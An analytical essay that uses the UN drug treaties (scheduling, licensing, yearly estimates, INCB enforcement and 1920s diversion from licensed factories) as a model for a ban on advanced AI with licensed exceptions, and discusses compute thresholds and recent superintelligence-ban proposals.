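# Drug scheduling and licensed medical use as a model for permitted AI development under a ban

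## What a ban with licensed exceptions is

A ban with licensed exceptions is a legal regime in which states generally forbid an activity but make narrow exceptions for named licence holders on stated conditions. International drug control works this way. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a UN treaty of 1961, generally forbids narcotics but allows their use in medicine and science, so hospitals can lawfully give patients morphine. Campaigners and some legislators now want to ban the most advanced artificial intelligence. If states adopted such a ban, could they still let some laboratories develop this AI under licence or international supervision, as they let some firms make morphine?

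A ban with licensed exceptions has five parts. The first is a general prohibition, under which a person who holds morphine without a prescription or licence breaks the law even if no harm follows. The second is a permitted purpose. Boister explains in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* that the convention requires states to limit the manufacture, trade, use and possession of the listed drugs exclusively to medical and scientific purposes. The third is licensing, which determines who may act for that purpose. The fourth is a ceiling on quantity. Each government submits a yearly estimate of its needs, and what it makes and imports may not exceed that figure. The fifth is tracing through records, statistical returns and an import certificate, which the exporting state must receive before it authorises a shipment.

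Each part is weaker without the others. Officials need tracing to check compliance with a ceiling, and without a ceiling, tracing only shows them where a surplus went after it has been made. The usual failure is diversion, in which a lawfully made or held item passes into unlawful hands or use. Most of the paperwork exists to help officials detect it.

International supervision in the drug system is also limited, because international bodies monitor national governments, which in turn deal with the firms, farmers and patients. Boister traces this arrangement to the principle of indirect control, which the League of Nations treaties followed before 1945 and the drafters of the Single Convention kept. An AI regime could copy it, or take the much larger step of putting an international body in direct charge of the permitted work.

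### Total bans and product regulation

The Single Convention nearly contained a total ban as well. Its third draft, from 1958, would have let an international body prohibit particularly dangerous narcotics even for medical use. Boister writes that the 1961 conference dropped the provision because the view prevailed that such drugs could have scientific and medical uses. States could still adopt stricter rules at home.

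A total ban is easier to enforce than a ban with licensed exceptions. If all morphine were illegal, finding any would be enough to prove a violation. Once some morphine is licensed, an inspector must also check the paperwork, because lawful and unlawful morphine are chemically identical. The Chemical Weapons Convention creates a similar difficulty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the convention's prohibition allows limited medical and research uses, and an international organisation sends inspectors to check compliance.

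Ordinary product regulation, unlike a ban, lets a firm make and sell a product as long as it meets the rules, and the state steps in when it does not. Approval regulation is stricter. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on their results. The model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may go on sale. The regulator judges whether the product is good enough but does not limit how much of it the country should have, so approval differs from a licensed exception even though nobody may sell the product before the regulator agrees. Morphine tablets in the United States fall under both systems, because the drug needs approval and the total supply must fit under a national quota.

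The difference matters for AI because much current policy regulates AI as a product. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British AI law, along with safety evidence before release and compulsory incident reports. A power to stop leaves development lawful until an authority intervenes, whereas a ban with licensed exceptions makes it unlawful until the developer has applied for permission and an authority has granted it.

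### The three drug treaties and the bodies that run them

Three UN treaties make up the present system. The Single Convention of 1961 replaced most earlier agreements and covers narcotics such as opium, morphine, heroin, cocaine and cannabis. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 extended control to stimulants, hallucinogens and other drugs that the 1961 conference had left out, though with lighter rules and no system of estimates. The 1988 Convention against Illicit Traffic strengthened criminal law and cooperation against traffickers, and added controls on precursor chemicals, which have lawful uses but are also needed by illicit drug makers.

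The World Health Organization's experts assess a drug and recommend where it belongs in the UN schedules, legal lists that group substances by level of control. The United States keeps its own schedules, with different numbering. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND), whose members are states, then votes on the recommendation. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of thirteen experts, confirms the estimates and monitors lawful supply. Under the 1988 treaty, it also monitors precursor chemicals and keeps a surveillance list of substances that the treaty does not yet schedule.

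Adding drugs to the international schedules takes time. Brookings' *Synthetic drug threats require a new international treaty* points out that governments meet only once a year in Vienna to consider new controls. At the March 2026 session they added two nitazenes, which are synthetic opioids, and one synthetic cannabinoid, while chemists went on designing new compounds. A yearly vote would fall even further behind AI, because the leading models can change several times between sessions.

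### What there would be to license in AI

Developers create a modern AI model through an automated process called training, rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts a set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on its training tasks. Current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights has the model.

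Training runs are usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of calculations they take. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Training on that scale requires specialised chips, thousands of them at the frontier, and these are far easier to find than a computer file. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, says that one H100, a common AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a town. Scher also guesses that about three factories in the world make the key component of these chips, but says the figure is hard to test.

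A licensing authority could therefore count chips and set a training threshold, an amount of FLOP above which a run needs approval or is illegal, but it could not infer a model's abilities from those numbers with any confidence. A packet of a scheduled narcotic has to show its exact drug content by weight or percentage, which a chemist can check, whereas a FLOP figure measures the computation used to train a model. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Better algorithms and data also let developers get more out of the same number of calculations each year. Inspecting the finished weights would not reliably reveal a model's abilities either, because researchers can identify some features inside a model but cannot say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training.

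Scher compares the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog and concludes that the driver should brake early. This supports a low threshold, which would also cover many harmless runs. Exceptions would then be more valuable, but also more numerous and so harder to supervise.

The uncertainty creates a drafting problem too. A drug schedule names substances, whereas some proposals would ban artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI at human level across all mental tasks) by defining it as whatever might cause human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to this approach. A court can apply such a definition only after the event. The essay proposes banning specific precursors at clear thresholds instead, as nuclear treaties do. This seems right, but a threshold set in FLOP (a count of computing operations) can stop tracking the AI ability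 that people fear, so the law would need regular revision.

### The push for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signers, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates. Under the statement, the ban would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

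*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own account, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have drafted a treaty to halt development towards superintelligence, define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. A system could meet the institute's definition but not MIRI's, so what a law banned would depend on which definition it used.

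Hardin also reports a poll that the institute released with the statement. In it, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% backed the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

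One signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because the proposal includes conditions for lifting the prohibition. But a condition for lifting a ban is different from an exception within it. The drug treaties allow licensed medical use while the prohibition on narcotics stands, and they set no date or test for ending it. The 2025 statement says when its prohibition could end but specifies no exceptions before then. Scientists could hardly reach a consensus on safety without research, and some of that research may need powerful models. The statement does not settle who, if anyone, may build them in the meantime.

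On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons, under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy or operate artificial superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, sent a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. A backbench bill is unlikely to pass without government support, so the letter is better evidence of political interest than of a coming law.

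In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI and creating a new federal agency, according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI* (2026). In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

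### Which treaties people have compared with AI

Writers on AI treaties have mostly looked to weapons for models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. The EU's AI Act is an exception, with roots in product-safety law. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors play a large part in developing it. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings even where the policy will not transfer, and that it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The same argument applies to a comparison with drugs.

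Wasil and colleagues examine a wider set of five case studies: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the US–Russian START treaties, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Their firmest lesson, on verification, comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the treaty until defectors exposed it.

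Scher adds the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but warns that the economic stakes were far smaller then. He compares a market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia's shares in 2025. These figures measure different things, so they give only a rough sense of the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on financial regulation and on controls over the precursors of chemical weapons rather than drugs.

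The literature review *International AI Institutions* comes closest to describing the drug system. One of its seven institutional models covers bodies that enforce bans, run licensing regimes and track key materials, which fairly describes what the INCB and its partner governments do, but its examples of that model include no drug-control body. The examples are the nuclear agency, arms control treaties and export-control groups. They also include, as neglected candidates, the chemical and biological weapons bodies, the shipping regulator and the convention on trade in endangered species, which has a database of import and export reports.

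People sometimes cite drug prohibition in informal arguments about AI as a warning about black markets, but this leaves out the licensed trade. There appears to be no published work that develops the lawful side of the narcotics treaties into a model for AI. Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. Private companies also make most of the world's morphine, under government licence, so the omission is a little surprising.

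## The 1961 Single Convention: tiers, licences and yearly estimates

Article 4 of the Single Convention, which limits drugs to medical and scientific purposes, is the basis for every licence to make morphine. The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975), the amended text now in force, opens with definitions of terms such as "poppy straw" and "stocks", but does not define "medical" or "scientific".

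Some writers have argued that a state could set up a legal cannabis market as a policy experiment and count it as a scientific purpose under the Convention. Lines and Barrett, in *Cannabis reform, 'medical and scientific purposes' and the Vienna Convention*, test this argument against the general rules for interpreting treaties. The argument looks weak, because a government could call almost any policy an experiment, and the limit to medical and scientific purposes would then exclude almost nothing. Still, a permitted purpose worded this broadly will attract such arguments. If an AI ban exempted "safety research", companies would have a strong reason to describe their ordinary work that way.

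The treaty also has two small exceptions for uses that are neither medical nor scientific. Industry may use a drug if the state makes sure that nobody can abuse it or recover the harmful substance from it. Firms may turn coca leaves into a flavouring that contains no alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes cocaine.

### The four UN schedules

The early drug treaties applied one set of rules to every drug. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) traces the tiers to a 1931 treaty. Germany, then the leading manufacturer of codeine, would not sign unless the controls on codeine were lighter than those on the stronger opiates. The negotiators compromised by putting morphine, heroin and cocaine in one group and codeine in another, so the tiers are partly a result of commercial bargaining as well as medicine.

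The Single Convention has four UN schedules, and their numbers do not follow their strictness. The table runs from the strictest to the lightest.

| UN schedule | Test for listing | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Especially liable to abuse and harm, with no substantial medical advantage over drugs outside Schedule IV | Heroin | All Schedule I controls, plus any special measures the state thinks necessary |
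| I | Abuse and harm similar to those of listed drugs, or convertible into a drug | Morphine | Licences, estimates, statistics, import and export papers, prescriptions, records |
| II | The same test, with the milder listed drugs as the comparison | Codeine | As Schedule I, but with lighter rules for retail sale |
| III | Preparations that people are unlikely to abuse and from which they cannot readily recover the drug | Some low-dose codeine medicines | No separate import and export papers; estimates cover only the drug that goes into them |

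UN Schedules I and II impose similar controls. A manufacturer of codeine, a Schedule II drug, needs the same licence, works under the same kind of yearly limit and files the same export papers as a manufacturer of morphine, which is in Schedule I. The difference is that states don't have to require a prescription for Schedule II drugs.

Every drug in UN Schedule IV is also in Schedule I, and Article 2(5) adds controls beyond those of Schedule I. A state must take any special measures it considers necessary for such a drug. It must also prohibit the drug's manufacture, trade, possession and use if it believes, given conditions in the country, that this is the best way to protect public health. Even then, it may allow the amounts needed for medical and scientific research, including clinical trials under its direct supervision and control.

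The Schedule IV provision is the closest the Single Convention comes to the mandatory ban that the 1961 conference rejected. It says that a state "shall" prohibit a drug if a condition is met, but each state decides whether it is met. Britain has decided that it is not met for heroin, which British doctors still prescribe for severe pain under the name diamorphine. Where a state does prohibit a Schedule IV drug, the drug can be used only for research, not for ordinary treatment. This is the arrangement in the treaty that most resembles a ban on advanced AI with an exception for research. However, the state that wants the research also supervises it, and no international body has to approve the project.

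### How a drug enters a UN schedule

To change the schedules, a party (a state that has joined the treaty) or the World Health Organization (WHO) first notifies the UN Secretary-General. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) guide *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), the notification should include the substance's name and chemical formula, with supporting evidence such as statistics or clinical results. The Secretary-General sends the notification to all parties for comment. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of independent specialists, then reviews the substance. According to Hallam and colleagues, the panel often starts with a preliminary review to decide whether the evidence justifies a full one, which covers chemistry, toxicity, dependence, medical use and illicit trade.

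The committee applies two tests, and a substance that meets either one can go on the list. A substance meets the similarity test if people are liable to abuse it in the same way as a drug already in UN Schedule I or II, with similar ill effects. It meets the convertibility test if it can be turned into such a drug.

With the similarity test, the committee doesn't have to define a dangerous drug in the abstract, but each new listing depends on older ones. Hallam and colleagues point out that in practice the comparison goes back to morphine, cocaine and cannabis, and that as of 2014 WHO had not reviewed cannabis or coca leaf since 1965. It has since reviewed both. A law against superintelligence could not begin with this test, because there would be no earlier case for comparison.

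WHO's recommendation goes to the CND, which has 53 member states. Under the Single Convention, the CND can accept or reject the change WHO recommends, but it cannot choose a different schedule or add a drug that WHO has not recommended. It decides by a simple majority of the members voting for or against. The 1971 convention gives the CND more freedom to depart from WHO's advice but requires 36 votes, two-thirds of the membership.

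A scheduling decision under the Single Convention binds each party as soon as it receives notice, including parties that voted against it and the many that have no seat on the CND. A party that objects has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review, and the decision stays in force during the review. States seldom give a majority of other states this much power over their criminal law. They probably accept it because they have already agreed to the treaty's rules for listed substances, and the CND decides only which substances those rules cover.

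Cannabis was the hardest recent test of the procedure. The 1961 treaty had put cannabis and its resin in UN Schedule IV beside heroin. *History, science, and politics of international cannabis scheduling, 2015–2021* links that listing to the near disappearance of cannabis medicines from pharmacies and of cannabis from research programmes. The treaty does not fully explain the decline, because cannabis had already been dropped from the official American list of medicines in the early 1940s. In January 2019 WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV but keeping it in Schedule I. The CND postponed its vote until December 2020, when it accepted the change by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. The proposal would have fallen nine votes short under the 1971 convention's rule.

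The vote only removed cannabis from the treaty's group of drugs with little medical value. Cannabis remains in UN Schedule I, so the limit to medical and scientific purposes still applies.

The dispute over coca leaf concerned the convertibility test. WHO (2026) reports that its experts, in their first full review of the leaf in more than 30 years, found no significant public health risk in traditional coca chewing or coca tea. They still advised keeping the leaf in UN Schedule I because turning it into cocaine is easy and profitable. Because WHO had proposed no change, the CND held no vote on the leaf in March 2026, although some states wanted it removed from the list.

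The Transnational Institute's *Coca review denouement* argues against this reasoning. It says that convertibility concerns chemicals whose molecules a manufacturer alters to make a drug, whereas cocaine is already in the leaf and a solvent merely extracts it. WHO's experts had never used the test for other plants, such as khat or kratom. The institute adds that a trafficker would need about 700,000 coca tea bags to obtain one kilogram of cocaine, and that these would cost far more than the kilogram's wholesale price in Europe. It also argues that the treaty's controls on coca growing and trade would still apply if the leaf were removed from the schedule, because they mention the plant by name.

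The last argument holds for growing coca but seems too strong for trading it. The rules on import certificates apply to "drugs", which the treaty defines as substances in UN Schedules I and II. If the leaf were removed from the schedules, a country that grows no coca would apparently no longer have to demand certificates for it. The tea-bag estimate covers only retail products, not bulk shipments of leaves. WHO's conclusion is therefore defensible as policy, even if its reading of "convertible" stretches the word. The same question would arise for AI models that are safe as released but that others could train into dangerous ones.

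### The delay, and the makers of new substances

Even when no state objects, listing takes months. On 21 November 2024 WHO recommended adding two nitazenes, N-pyrrolidino metonitazene and N-pyrrolidino protonitazene, to UN Schedule I. Nitazenes are opioids, and some are more potent than fentanyl. The CND voted in March 2025, and the UN Secretariat informed the US government on 9 June 2025, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration (2026). For the United States, international control therefore began 200 days after WHO's recommendation.

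That figure leaves out the time a drug circulates before WHO acts. The United Nations (2026) transcript of the next March session gives some idea of that time. When the CND considered another nitazene, N-desethyl etonitazene, WHO's representative said that at least ten countries had reported it and that laboratories had confirmed it in at least three deaths. WHO's experts had met in October 2025, and their recommendation then waited five months for the CND to meet, when 49 states voted in favour and none against.

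Some of the delay comes from underfunding. Hallam and colleagues report that WHO's expert committee once put off its regular meetings for six years for lack of funds. The treaty requires WHO's advice but does not guarantee a budget for it.

Makers of new substances can exploit the interval because the UN schedules mostly list drugs one at a time. A chemist can easily make a slight change to a listed molecule and sell the result, which stays outside the treaty until WHO and the CND have acted on it. For example, N-pyrrolidino protonitazene, listed in 2025, and N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene, listed in 2026, contain the same atoms and differ only in where a three-carbon chain joins the rest of the molecule. The US delegate in 2026 complained of profiteers who "tinker with chemical structures to bypass existing regulations", though the two listings do not prove that makers moved from one of these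 drugs to the other to escape control.

Some governments have responded by controlling whole families of molecules. China told the 2026 session that it had already scheduled nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as classes. Singapore took a narrower approach. The Central Narcotics Bureau's *Amendment to the First Schedule of the Misuse of Drugs Act* (2026) lists the year's two new nitazenes from 1 June, along with specified isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms arranged differently. Class-wide control removes much of the reward for making small changes to a molecule, but it covers molecules that nobody has tested, some of which might have made useful medicines. Its value therefore depends partly on how easily researchers can get a licence to study those molecules.

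The Single Convention allows faster, provisional control. While WHO is still reviewing a substance, the CND may order all parties to treat it as a Schedule I drug. The 1971 convention has a weaker version that each state may apply or ignore. Britain used that version in 2014 for mephedrone, a stimulant. Hallam and colleagues describe this as the first use of provisional control under the conventions. They object that provisional control restricts a substance before anyone has examined it scientifically, which can keep a useful medicine from patients. The objection is fair for drugs such as ketamine, an anaesthetic that hospitals in poor countries depend on, but it is a weak objection to controlling a nitazene with no known medical use.

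The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) also runs an online system through which officials share reports of suspicious shipments and other incidents involving new substances. Its *Contribution to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs 2024 mid-term review* shows that the number of incidents shared rose from 1,840 in 2019 to 79,866 in 2023. The number of registered users also rose more than eightfold, so the figures are better evidence of growth in reporting than of growth in the trade. Police can use a report the same day, but it does not make a substance illegal.

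### Licences and shipments

National governments control scheduled drugs through licences. Article 29 requires them to license manufacture and control the premises, and licensed manufacturers must also obtain periodic permits that state which drugs they may make and how much. Article 30 requires licences for trade and distribution, and prescriptions for supplying Schedule I drugs to patients. Governments must also stop firms from building up more stock than normal business requires. Manufacturers, traders, scientists and hospitals must record every acquisition and disposal and keep the records for at least two years. Opium growing is under stricter rules, which require a state agency to buy the whole crop.

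State enterprises do not need a licence, presumably because the drafters saw little point in a government licensing itself. As a result, no separate authority has to approve what a state factory does, though the national ceiling on quantity still applies.

Article 31 governs international trade, and it requires separate papers for every shipment. Suppose that a wholesaler wants to import 20 kilograms of morphine:

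1. The wholesaler obtains an import certificate, a device that dates from the 1920s, from its own government.
2. The foreign manufacturer takes the certificate to its government and applies for an export authorisation. That government must not knowingly allow exports beyond the importing country's estimates.
3. The authorisation states the drug, the quantity, both firms and a time limit. One copy travels with the morphine and another goes to the importing government.
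4. When the shipment arrives, the importing government writes the amount received on the authorisation and sends it back.

If only 18 kilograms arrive, both governments have a document that shows the shortfall, so a thief would have to deceive or corrupt officials in two countries to hide it. Customs officers must detain any consignment that arrives without an authorisation, and the treaty forbids shipments to post office boxes. These rules protect the drug while it travels between two licensed firms, but once the importer has it, its security depends on the importer's government.

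### Estimates and the ceiling on supply

The estimates system sets the total quantity. Under Article 19 each government tells the INCB every year how much of each drug it expects the country to consume, how much its factories will use to make other drugs, and how much it plans to have in stock on 31 December. It also states any addition to special stocks, which a government holds for its own purposes and for exceptional circumstances. For most drugs the total of the estimates is:

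*consumption + use in manufacture + additions to special stocks + the amount needed to raise ordinary stocks to the planned level*

For opium and synthetic drugs, a government may instead use its planned production or manufacture if that figure is higher.

The INCB examines these estimates, may ask for an explanation of most of them, and either confirms them or amends them with the government's consent. If the INCB and the government disagree, the INCB may publish its own estimate, though Article 12 does not specify which figure then binds the country. If a government sends no estimate, the INCB sets one. It also asks states outside the treaty for estimates. Parties may not knowingly export more to a country than its estimated total, so the system can limit supply even to a country that never joined.

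Article 21 uses the estimates to limit how much a country may make and import each year. Officials can calculate the limit only after the year has ended. They add up what the country actually consumed and used in manufacture (each counted only up to its estimate), what it exported, what it needed to bring stocks up to the planned level, and what it acquired for special purposes. They then subtract any seized drugs that the government released for lawful use and anything it moved from special stocks to civilians.

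As an illustration, an imaginary country began the year with 120 kilograms of morphine in stock and had no special stocks.

| Morphine, kg (illustrative) | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 400 | 380 |
| Use in making other drugs | 100 | 100 |
| Stock on 31 December | 150 | 230 |
| Exports | – | 40 |
| Manufacture | – | 300 |
| Imports | – | 330 |

The estimates totalled 530 kilograms: 400 for consumption, 100 for manufacture and 30 to raise the stock from 120 to 150. The ceiling was 380 + 100 + 40 + 30 = 550 kilograms. The country made and imported 630 kilograms, 80 more than the ceiling, which left its stock at 230 instead of 150.

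The INCB must now deduct the excess from the next year's supply. If the government plans the same consumption and manufacture again, it needs 500 kilograms and nothing extra for stock. The deduction reduces the total to 420 kilograms, but the country can still meet its needs by drawing the other 80 from the warehouse. The deduction removes the surplus without punishing anybody, which probably helps governments accept it.

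Suppose the country then closes its factory and imports all its morphine from four suppliers. Each supplier's government sees its own shipments but may not know about the other three. The INCB receives trade returns from all of them every quarter, and by the autumn it can see that they have sent 450 kilograms, 30 more than the total. It may then notify the exporting governments, which must refuse further shipments for the rest of the year, though they may make an exception where the drug is essential to treat the sick.

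The importing government can also end the stoppage by filing a supplementary estimate. If it needs another 20 kilograms, it declares 50, to cover the 30 it has over-imported and the 20 still to come. The total rises to 470 and trade resumes. Any government may file such an estimate during the year, with an explanation, so the ceiling can rise when a government declares a greater need. The INCB reviews nearly 600 supplementary estimates a year, about three per country. Without them, an epidemic or a new cancer hospital could exhaust a country's allowance before the year ends. But they also mean that the system can only hold a country to what its government declares. Even if doctors prescribe far too much, the country will stay within its limit as long as the government's estimates include the excess.

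They can also balance because of how the treaty defines consumption and stocks. The International Narcotics Control Board's *Extracts from the INCB's 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs Training Material* explains that "consumption" means the transfer of a drug from wholesale to retail, so morphine counts as consumed when it reaches a pharmacy or hospital. If wholesalers in the example had delivered 20 more kilograms to pharmacies on 30 December, recorded consumption would have risen to 400 and the overshoot would have fallen to 60, although no patient had received an extra dose. The treaty also excludes drugs held by pharmacies from its definition of stocks, so the national totals do not show diversion from a pharmacy or a patient.

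Reporting is also slow. Governments report trade every quarter, but they have until 30 June of the following year to report manufacture, consumption and stocks. If a factory makes too much in January, the INCB may not learn of it for almost 18 months.

### What the INCB can enforce

The INCB's firmest powers are those over quantities. When it finds an excess under Article 21, that amount must be deducted from the country's limit. When it notifies exporting states that a country has imported too much, they are legally required to stop exporting to it. It can also reduce the estimates of a country whose opium has leaked into the illicit trade, after considering that country's explanation. These powers work best against countries that depend on imports. A country that makes all its own morphine has no foreign suppliers to cut off, so the deduction works only if its own government enforces it.

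Article 14 deals with broader failures, which the INCB has to address by persuasion. If it has objective reasons to believe that a country is seriously endangering the treaty's aims, it may ask the government for an explanation or propose consultations, which stay confidential. It may then call on the government to take remedial measures. It may also propose a study inside the country, but the government decides whether to hold one and must approve any expert the INCB offers to send. If these steps fail, the INCB may bring the matter before the other parties, the CND and the Economic and Social Council, and may publish a report, which must include the government's reply if the government asks.

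The last step is an embargo. The INCB may recommend that parties stop exporting drugs to the country, importing drugs from it, or both. Article 14 requires a two-thirds majority of the whole board, which is nine of its thirteen members. Each state then decides whether to follow the recommendation. The INCB cannot fine a government, close a factory or withdraw a licence, and it needs permission to enter a warehouse. According to its mid-term review, it made 20 country missions between 2019 and 2023, a rate at which it would need more than 40 years to visit every party once.

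Persuasion may work better here than in arms control, because most governments want morphine to reach patients and not the illegal market. The INCB has found that many governments lack the staff and skills to apply the treaty fully, which an embargo would not fix. Article 14 *bis*, added by the 1972 amendments, lets the INCB recommend technical or financial help instead. An AI treaty could not rely on goodwill as much, since a government might see an advantage in secretly doing the work it had promised to prevent.

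Article 14 also limits the evidence the INCB can use to open proceedings. The information must come from governments, UN bodies, or certain other international organisations that the CND has approved. Newspaper investigations do not qualify, nor does testimony from insiders like the defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

The INCB has almost no oversight of special stocks. Governments report what they acquire for these stocks but need not report how much they hold, and Article 13 forbids the INCB to express an opinion on the statistics for special purposes. For drugs, this is a modest concession that mostly protects the secrecy of emergency and military medical reserves. The same clause in an AI treaty would exempt military laboratories from supervision.

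## Diversion from the lawful drug trade, 1920s to 1980s

In the 1920s the illicit market drew most of its heroin and morphine from licensed factories in western and central Europe. The Hague Convention of 1912 required governments to confine these drugs to medical and legitimate uses, but it let each government decide how, and it created no international body to check compliance. Some of its duties required only "best endeavours". A licensed factory could sell heroin in bulk to a merchant abroad without breaking its own country's law, and nobody had to show that the drug was for medical use.

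### What the licensed factories sold

Dutch police uncovered one of the best-known cases at a chemical works in Naarden, near Amsterdam. *The Drug Evil* (1929), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, gives the firm's exports for 1927 and the first half of 1928 as 3,015 kilograms of heroin, 932 of morphine and 60 of cocaine. Most of these drugs went to China, Japan, Turkey and Austria. The heroin alone was more than twenty times Britain's annual medical need.

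The Australian and N.Z. Press Association's *Drugs from Holland* (1929) reports that Sir Malcolm Delevingne, the British member of the League of Nations' Opium Advisory Committee, gave the committee a figure of nearly two tons of heroin for 1927 alone, enough to supply Britain for 12 years. Both comparisons imply that Britain needed about 150 kilograms a year, so the two accounts agree, though they probably draw on the same Dutch investigation.

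Naarden had competitors. Russell Pasha, the Englishman who ran Egypt's narcotics bureau, traced drugs from a Cairo carpet seller back to firms in Zurich, Basel and Mulhouse. *Illegal Drug Trade*, a news report of his statement to the League in January 1930, says that the Mulhouse firm made and exported more than six tons of heroin between 1926 and 1929. Russell put the world's medical need at less than two tons a year, so the Mulhouse firm alone was exporting roughly enough heroin to meet it.

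The League's secretariat estimated the total from import and export returns. Renborg (1964), a former official of the secretariat, reports that it found at least 100 tons of narcotics had left countries with licensed factories for unknown destinations from 1925 to 1929. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter (2012), in *Change is Possible*, compare lawful production with legitimate demand and give a lower figure, about 16 tons of morphine and heroin a year, or 80 tons over the period. The League's total also included cocaine (Bayer and Ghodse, 1999), which may account for much of the gap. The two estimates are of the same order. They are also consistent with *Large World Surplus*, a press report on the League's opium board, which says that factories made 12 tons of morphine beyond the world's legitimate needs in 1929 alone.

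### The import certificates of 1925

The Geneva Convention of 1925 introduced the first remedy, which targeted merchants abroad by requiring an import certificate for lawful exports. The Single Convention still requires these certificates. The 1925 treaty also created the Permanent Central Board, a panel of independent experts that monitored trade statistics and later became the INCB. If a country was accumulating drugs or becoming a centre of illicit traffic, the board could recommend an embargo on it, even if it had never joined the treaty.

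The convention came into force in September 1928, and the board started work the next year. It had a quick effect in western Europe. By 1933 the advisory committee could say that the sources of supply there "appear to be rapidly drying up".

Some western European manufacturers, however, had responded to curbs on their exports by moving their factories to a southern European country that licensed them without controlling where the drugs went. At a meeting before the 1931 drug conference, that country surprised the others by claiming a share of world morphine and heroin production. It said it had exported over two tons of morphine and over four tons of heroin in the first half of 1930. Renborg writes that none of these drugs appeared in the statistics of lawful imports. He does not name the country, but the details fit Turkey, to which the League's Council made a special appeal about its factories.

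In six months, that country exported more than twice as much heroin as Russell Pasha had said the world needed for medicine in a year. The committee summoned the government to a public meeting and condemned it in front of its foreign minister. The government then cancelled the licences and joined the drug treaties, and the committee repeated the procedure with two more countries in the region. Renborg credits the public exposure, though he may give it too much weight because he was a League official writing in praise of old colleagues. The committee did, however, have few other means of pressure on a state outside the system. AI developers could move in the same way to a state with large data centres that stayed outside a ban.

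Other manufacturers stayed where they were and changed the molecule. The 1925 treaty listed particular drugs, and morphine derivatives missing from the list needed no certificate. Bayer and Ghodse call one of these, benzyl-morphine, the first designer drug, because it could replace morphine and buyers could easily turn it back into morphine. *Esters of Morphine* (1953) identifies the main substitute as benzoylmorphine, a different compound with a similar name. This seems likelier, since benzoylmorphine is an ester, a type of compound that chemists can split easily. Whichever compound it was, the makers could sell it openly and leave the buyer to recover the morphine.

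The certificates themselves were also unreliable. An official in Hamburg could not easily tell whether a distant ministry had really signed one, and a corrupt ministry could issue a genuine certificate for a false purpose. A stricter rule for heroin later required the importing government to make a formal request and the exporter to consign the drug to a government department instead of a private firm. By 1935 the main exporters, Germany, France, Britain and Switzerland, had found that very few importing countries followed it. If most lawful orders arrive with incomplete papers, officials can't use missing papers to identify suspicious orders. The League of Nations' *Report to the Council on the Work of the Twentieth Session* (1935) records that the committee responded by writing to all the governments concerned to remind them of the rule.

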